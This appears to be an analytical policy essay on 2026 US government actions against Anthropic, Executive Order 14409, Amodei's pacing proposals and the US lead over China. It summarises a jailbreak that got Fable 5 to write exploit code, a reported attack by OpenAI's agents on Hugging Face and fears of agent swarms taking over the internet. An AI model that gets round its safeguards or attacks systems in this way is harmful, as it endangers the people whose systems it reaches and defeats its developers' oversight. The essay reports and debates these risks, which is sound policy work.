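Legislators defend weapons programs mainly because they bring jobs, and these contracts bring few to any one district. Data centers bring more, though companies build them mostly for commercial customers. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill that would even add to the companies' obligations by requiring large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents.

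Former officials give AI developers contacts and credibility. Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency until 2024, joined OpenAI's board that year. Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary, joined an Anthropic advisory council in 2025. They could argue against a halt in private. But such connections did not protect Anthropic from the designation, which the Pentagon was still defending a month after Panetta's brief.

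### Changing suppliers and doing without

Claude's military contracts did not protect it when the president ordered agencies to stop using it. The military had built it into classified systems, and Hegseth himself praised its "exquisite capabilities", yet agencies began to comply within hours. Anthropic had plenty of support outside the government, including a joint brief from several industry groups, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). But the groups' members were protecting their own freedom as suppliers, which is a different cause from protecting military AI. After the designation and the Commerce Department's June order that took two Anthropic models offline, contractors feared that the administration would judge them by their public positions, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk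 designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

So a determined president can make the Pentagon give up a particular company's AI. The dispute doesn't show whether a president could make it give up frontier AI altogether, because the military always had a substitute. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. He added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael was the official who had pushed Anthropic out, so he is not a neutral judge of the results.

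Even with substitutes, some of the work had still not been moved when the 180 days ran out on 1 September. In March, after the ban, U.S. Central Command was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites. This did not break Trump's order, which allowed six months for the changeover. But it does suggest that commanders would strongly resist losing such tools in wartime with nothing to replace them.

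Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, was a closer test of whether officials would do without an advanced model. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, a month after the designation. Despite the ban, the White House held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it around the same time. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment". Judge Lin took the talks as evidence that nobody really feared sabotage. The talks also show how much the government wanted a capability it could not easily get elsewhere.

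A company that stopped training new models on its own would have little effect on what the military can do. It would keep its military customers only until a rival offered something clearly better, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers so that it can change vendors. OpenAI reached a deal on the day Anthropic was excluded, which shows how quickly the Pentagon can switch. Unilateral restraint creates the same problem between states. A halt that bound every American developer would remove the threat from domestic rivals. The Pentagon would still object that China might continue, as officials did before they signed any of these contracts.

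The dispute also raised the possibility that the government might punish a developer for stopping training. The September ruling probably doesn't extend to that, because it concerned limits on how the military may use a product, and a developer that stopped training but kept supplying its existing models would impose no new limits. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is harder to dismiss, but he dropped the idea before any court could decide whether the law covers the terms on which a company supplies AI. Forcing a company to train a new model it considers too dangerous would require an even broader reading of the law.

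## The June 2026 export order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within five hours, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The company was already fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designation in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The episode is of interest to campaigners for a halt because it shows how fast the government can act against a frontier developer.

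### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work.

Anthropic and the security agencies were already in dispute over who could use the original Mythos, released in April. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

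Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

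On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to do either and that the administration issued the order reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

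### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The words "wherever located" extended the requirement to foreigners inside the United States. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents, but showing controlled technology to an Indian engineer in Seattle on a work visa legally counts as exporting it to India.

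Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and many of them reach Claude through other companies' software. If 500 employees of an American firm use a coding tool that sends their requests to Fable 5, Anthropic may see a single corporate account, yet serving one employee on a work visa would break the rule. Some of Anthropic's own staff were also foreign nationals. With Lutnick threatening criminal and civil penalties, the company decided it could comply only by shutting everyone out.

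Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on one company privately and with immediate effect. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation does not explain why Canadian civilians, for example, should need a license.

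It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

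The government's best argument is probably that access gives away some of the technology, because Chinese laboratories can use that access for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

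The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he argued that export law clearly covers a model's weights and arguably covers some of its answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. He thought a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to strike down.

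### The jailbreak and the terms for lifting the order

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His letter did not describe the jailbreak, which officials explained to Anthropic verbally. Sacks said publicly that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable.

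That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model the company tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, this jailbreak gave Chinese intelligence nothing it did not already have. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting its position.

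The jailbreak could still be a bad sign even if what it produced was harmless, because one gap in the safeguards is some evidence of others. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, and anyone who got past all of them would have a model that Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human hackers. Anthropic replied that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that no developer can rule one out. It warned that the government's standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Developers could still train new models during such a halt.

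Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether he had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and what it would take for him to lift the order.

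Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. He let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so restoring it first makes more sense if his main worry was who had the model rather than what it might do.

He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but caused more harmless programming requests to be refused. It promised government testers earlier access to new models, staff to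 help them and computing power. None of these commitments concerned how soon Anthropic could train its next model or how large that model could be.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. He had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

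In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Public release can come later still. This differs a little from how people often describe the order, as creating a 30-day NSA review before a model's release.

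The benchmarks cover only hacking. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a 10 June essay in which Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. A model that hacked poorly but resisted correction by its developers would not be a covered frontier model. However, developers can ask the government to assess models still "under development", so officials might learn about a dangerous model before it is finished.

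The agencies had until 1 August to set up the framework, but the government began steering releases before then. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. It called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Sam Altman wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The government had not imposed a license requirement on OpenAI, but the company had just seen what happened to a competitor that did not satisfy the administration.

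Anthropic agreed to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order also created. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country still had no trusted, standardized way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the NSA has filled that gap.

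### Security measure, misunderstanding or leverage

In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis wrote that the government might have had a legitimate security concern, even if it overreacted. He was mainly answering European politicians who saw the shutdown as proof that Washington held a "kill switch" over its allies. The NSA's earlier push for controls and the request to OpenAI support his view. But the government had tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that a corporate complaint had then been enough to disable the model within 24 hours.

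On the first night, Anthropic called the affair a "misunderstanding". That could explain the events of that Friday, when officials presented their evidence verbally and set a 90-minute deadline, but not why the two sides were at an impasse the following Tuesday, after days of meetings between people who understood the jailbreak well.

EFF, a digital rights group, viewed the order as political retaliation against a company that the administration had repeatedly singled out. Pete Hegseth gave this view some support by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The published terms partly support him, because they include nothing about autonomous weapons or surveillance, the two subjects of that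 dispute. Officials did get a promise of cooperation on future models.

These readings are compatible. Officials had probably worried about Mythos for weeks, and the Amazon report gave them something specific to act on. The bad relationship better explains why Anthropic got a deadline and a worldwide ban while OpenAI got a request.

An administration committed to winning the AI race took two of America's most capable models off the market. Dean Ball, who had advised it on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the program to promote American AI abroad was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision-makers. Critics argued that such controls would help China. Sacks defended the order, though he used the same argument against pre-release testing two months later. Companies had cited the fear of foreign rivals to oppose regulation in 2025, and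 the government now gave it as the official reason for the most drastic restriction any American developer had faced.

### What power would reach a training run

The order kept customers from a finished model for 18 days. It did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop any training, and it did not prevent the company's American employees from using Mythos 5 to help build the next model. The order came closest to slowing development when the company's foreign employees lost access for two weeks.

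The Commerce Department could impose stricter controls at that point. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would hardly affect customers, who never receive them, but would shut out staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He thinks this would eventually make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the foreign researchers they rely on. Even so, it would slow training but not stop it, because a team of American citizens working in an American data center exports nothing.

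Trump's order adds no power over training. Section 3(c) bars reading Section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. It leaves powers under other laws alone, so Lutnick could impose a license requirement ten days later without contradicting it. But he needed a law that already covered exports, and no equivalent law covers training.

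Presidents also have emergency economic powers, which they mostly use for sanctions. These powers cover property in which foreigners have an interest, and the emergency must come largely from abroad. They would be hard to apply to an American company training a model at home, unless the government argued that foreign spies were about to steal the model. The Defense Production Act fits somewhat better because it concerns domestic industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. DX ratings rest on the same act, so a president might also try to use it to take chips or electricity away from a training run. That would be a new use of the law, which Congress wrote to increase production for defense.

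The government could instead use its power over releases to discourage training. A company has much less reason to spend billions training a model if it expects to lose its market on launch day. If officials announced that they would block any model trained beyond a certain size, many investors would decline to fund one. This would deter a company that wanted to sell the model but not one that wanted to use it internally to speed up its research, which is what worries people most about recursive self-improvement. The policy would also rest on the same disputed reading of export law as the June order.

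A law from Congress would be far more secure. Amodei had asked for one that month, but his proposal would let the government "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testers found too dangerous. A developer could still finish training the model and keep it.

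## The 2026 proposals to slow down and the size of the American lead

Throughout the autumn of 2026, Amodei argued that frontier developers, including his own company, should slow down. By the end of November, he wanted regulators to be able to block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. He never argued that developers should stop, and China was one of his main reasons. His proposals depend on how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones.

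### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

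Amodei's plan had three steps. Every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

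Amodei wrote that if the democracies slowed AI development by themselves, their pacing would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Amodei therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backed: restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorized distillation.

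Amodei accepted the security framing. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But he also wanted to slow down because he saw AI itself as a danger, and he based how much to slow down on the danger from China. Aschenbrenner had proposed in 2024 to build up a lead and use it for safety later, whereas Amodei wanted to start using it now.

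Anthropic already had a similar rule for itself. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

### The November proposals

Amodei published a second part of the essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behavior fits what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. He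 still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

He also proposed a legal waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. If each model helps to build the next, a wait at every step slows the cycle and gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successor.

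Other parts of the proposed law would regulate more of developers' internal work than the June export order did. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. An agency such as CAISSI, the American testing center, would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be. CAISSI is currently weak, which would make it an odd choice for this role.

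Amodei paired these domestic rules with stricter measures against China. Substack blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei asked for the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Amodei responded to worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The post accepts that the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a foreign government deciding whether to slow its own developers would want better evidence. Embedded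 evaluators could supply it, although Mowshowitz says the companies have so far given them less than full employee access.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that developers must keep building smarter AI. It recognized that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarizes the shared standards OpenAI wanted. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI thought perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was the most promising basis for the thresholds. It said it had paused work on its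 most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

OpenAI set its limit by what people can control, whereas Amodei's condition depends on how close China is, so the two could conflict. Suppose a model reaches a threshold, its developer cannot show that the safeguards work, and China is two months behind. OpenAI's standard would require the developer to wait until it could show that they work, while Amodei's condition would allow a wait of only two months. Neither position is quite that rigid in practice. Amodei, for example, also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

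### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argues that this figure understates the lead by about two months because Epoch dates each model by its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

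| Estimate from | Basis | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | Public release dates and general capabilities | December 2026 | About 7 months on average |
| ChinaTalk | Epoch's figure plus two months for unreleased American models | December 2026 | About 9 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models against earlier closed models on cyber tasks | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
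| Amodei, cited by WPXI | None given | 30 November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The British figure is the lowest partly because it covers only hacking. It is also the only one with a clear trend, as the gap has narrowed since 2025.

A seven-month American lead means that Chinese developers would need seven months to match what American models can do today. If every American developer halted and China carried on unaffected, China would catch up in seven months. If the Americans worked at half speed instead, China would gain half a month on them each month and catch up in 14 months. In general, if the lead is L months and American work continues at a fraction s of its former speed, China catches up after L/(1 − s) months.

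| American speed | China draws level after | American progress in that time | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 7 months | None | 7 months |
| Half | 14 months | 7 months' worth | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 21 months' worth | 7 months |

The last column is the same in every row because a gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period, but the total delay before China draws level always equals the lead. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. A lead of seven months allows only seven months, and even the top of his own range allows only a year. The rest would have to come from holding China back with export controls or from China agreeing to slow down too.

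The measures he actually proposed would shorten the lead much less. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but the lead would shrink by that much only if every American developer stopped all work for that long. Anthropic postponed one stage of training for one model. If the waiting period stretched the time between model generations from six months to seven, American developers would work at six-sevenths of their former speed, and China would take 49 months to draw level. Investors did not seem to regard the delay as expensive either. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

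Half speed may also be less drastic than it sounds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At half speed, the company would return to roughly its 2025 pace. China would gain on it only to the extent that Chinese developers have also sped up, as the example above assumes they have.

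### Whether slowing the leader slows the follower

The worked example also assumes that China carries on as before when the Americans slow down. ChinaTalk's article challenges this. Chinese developers gain a good deal from following closely behind American ones, which the article compares to a cyclist riding in the shelter of the rider in front. They distill American models, buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what American companies paid a few months earlier, and read about techniques already shown to work. Sometimes spies also steal secrets.

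To estimate the size of this effect, the ChinaTalk article relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The article adds those 6.5 months to Epoch's seven and concludes that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The figures are consistent with each other, but the 13-to-14-month figure depends on IFP's estimate of distillation, for which there is little evidence.

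If this is right, an American slowdown leaves China with less to follow. Suppose that following always halves China's gap, so that it is now seven months behind instead of 14. If the Americans halt, China gains on them by only half a month each month, because the benefit of following shrinks as the gap does. It draws level after 14 months instead of seven, or after 28 if the Americans work at half speed. The United States could therefore halt for 14 months without falling behind, which is within the year or two that Amodei wanted.

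The article examines milder policies than a halt, such as limiting developers' use of computing power or of AI that automates research. Because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, giving up a large share of that power shortens the lead less than people might expect. If the American advantage fell from IFP's figure of 16-fold to eightfold, by the same relationship American developers would still be almost 10 months ahead, instead of 13, before accounting for distillation. The ChinaTalk article predicts that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

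Under the other policy, developers would test finished models for longer before releasing them. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. The author acknowledges that this is not pacing, since American capabilities would keep advancing inside the companies. The lead measured by public releases would also shrink as soon as the Americans began to wait, even if the true gap did not.

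Several things could make the estimate of 14 months too high:

- Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned, and existing American models might stay on sale during a halt. They could go on distilling those models until they caught up, in which case they would need closer to seven months than 14.
- IFP's estimate of distillation could be wrong. If following is worth three months instead of seven, China would draw level after about 10.
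- The 13-month figure comes from an advantage in computing power that might not last. China could smuggle more chips or make more of its own, and its government might spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead.
- An average across all capabilities may hide the one that matters most. Chinese companies seem to have copied most heavily in coding, where they are also closest to the Americans. Alibaba's campaign to extract Anthropic's models' abilities, disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. A model that codes well can help to build its successor, so a follower that got far enough in coding might no longer need anyone to follow.

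American developers are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, an American slowdown will no longer slow China by limiting what it can distill. But China should then fall further behind, toward the 13 or 14 months expected from its computing power, so the United States could accept about the same delay.

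The argument supports some American regulation without a treaty, as the author intends. It gives less support to an indefinite halt, because even if China gains a great deal from following the leader, it would still catch up with one that stopped permanently.

### Whether any lead would be enough

Skeptics of pacing think China would overtake the United States. Elliot Leavy called the plan a gift to China (Leavy, 2026, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*) and agreed with President Trump, who dismissed the calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The skeptics can also use Amodei's own premise that AI is already speeding up its own development, because if that is true, a lead given up may be lost for good. The measurements are also too rough to rely on, since a government that believed it was nine months ahead might be only four months ahead where it mattered.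 A cautious government would give up less than its whole estimated lead, and the skeptics would prefer that it give up none.

But catching up is easier than overtaking, because a country that catches up partly by copying has to do original work to go further, and Chinese companies would have to do it with far less computing power. Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei does, especially if China had to push the frontier a long way itself. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise thought China was too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger the Western lead. Neither view would be very reassuring if rapid self-improvement began at a level of capability that China could reach by following.

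Qian objects instead that no lead will ever feel large enough to justify slowing down. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year, but people still described China as catching up or even winning. She thinks anxiety makes them treat Chinese ambitions as achievements and isolated examples as the whole picture.

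She examines several supposed Chinese advantages behind this anxiety. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China supposedly has more data, but most text on the internet is not in Chinese, and developers increasingly need specialized training data, which Chinese companies still buy from abroad. She argues that none of this would let China take the lead during a slowdown. Her argument is convincing for a slowdown of months, but a halt of several years would give China time to make more of its own chips.

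Amodei's essay shows the difficulty she describes. He wants the lead to be as large as possible because it provides room to slow down, but slowing down uses it up. If the size of the lead becomes a goal in itself, there is always a reason to put off slowing down until the lead is bigger. Qian points out that one way to widen it is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, the development Amodei most wants to slow. Governments could avoid postponing the slowdown indefinitely by deciding in advance how much of the lead to use, an amount Amodei's proposals don't specify. A government might, for example, commit to two months of delay whenever the United States is more than six months ahead by agreed measures.

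A few months' lead is also unlikely to decide anything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also affect who wins wars. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

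If Bauschard's doubt is justified, halting alone has a payoff above 0 in the game of halting and racing. The UK AI Security Institute's figures suggest that a lead of months could matter in hacking, because a country with better tools could find weaknesses before its rival repaired them. But that advantage would be temporary and of a familiar kind. A lead is decisive only if the leader can turn it into a permanent advantage before the follower catches up, and nobody has yet shown that seven months would be enough.

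### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government responded within two days of the first essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, KPBS reports. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The commerce ministry took it as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But the essay was a chief executive's proposal, not government policy, and Trump had rejected the slowdown, calling it part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

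The *Global Times* also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research at a Shenzhen institute, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company turns from an ordinary business into "strategic infrastructure". His point is close to securitization theory, and it applies to Amodei as much as to Trump, because a company that describes its product this way gives governments at home and abroad a reason to treat the company as part of a state's power.

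Some Americans made the same complaint. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, the journalist Alex Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". Some Chinese engineers distrust Amodei too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own programming skill within a year. Liu keeps working on AI because other companies would go on without him, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Amodei gives much the same reason for not stopping while China continues.

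Beijing has an obvious interest in attacking export controls, so its reply doesn't prove that it would refuse a joint slowdown, and it began discussing AI with Washington later that month. But Amodei's terms were poor for China, which would have to slow down while it was behind and accept measures meant to keep it there. In the game of halting and racing, a joint halt was worth 3 to each side. Suppose it is worth only 1 to Beijing because it also preserves an American lead. Then, even if Beijing trusts Washington to halt, it does better by racing unless the risk of catastrophe is above 75%, up from 25% in the original game.

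Amodei could reply that export controls give Beijing a reason to negotiate, since Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for a verified slowdown. But according to Diario TI's summary, the September plan would have the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls, so it did not include the concession China most wants.

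## The White House accord and the US–China talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei published his first call for a slower pace, President Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. The two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to hold talks about the technology's risks. According to Bessent, the leaders also agreed in November that humans must stay involved in military decisions. They did not agree to any limit on AI development, and Bessent continued to describe the American lead as his country's best protection.

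### The September agreement

Trump set low expectations for the summit, writing beforehand that AI would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi sounded more cautious and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

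Bessent spent the weekend before the summit working on an incident channel with Chinese officials, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House said both leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed the dialogue and the channel in *Urgent* (2026) but called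 the technology AI.

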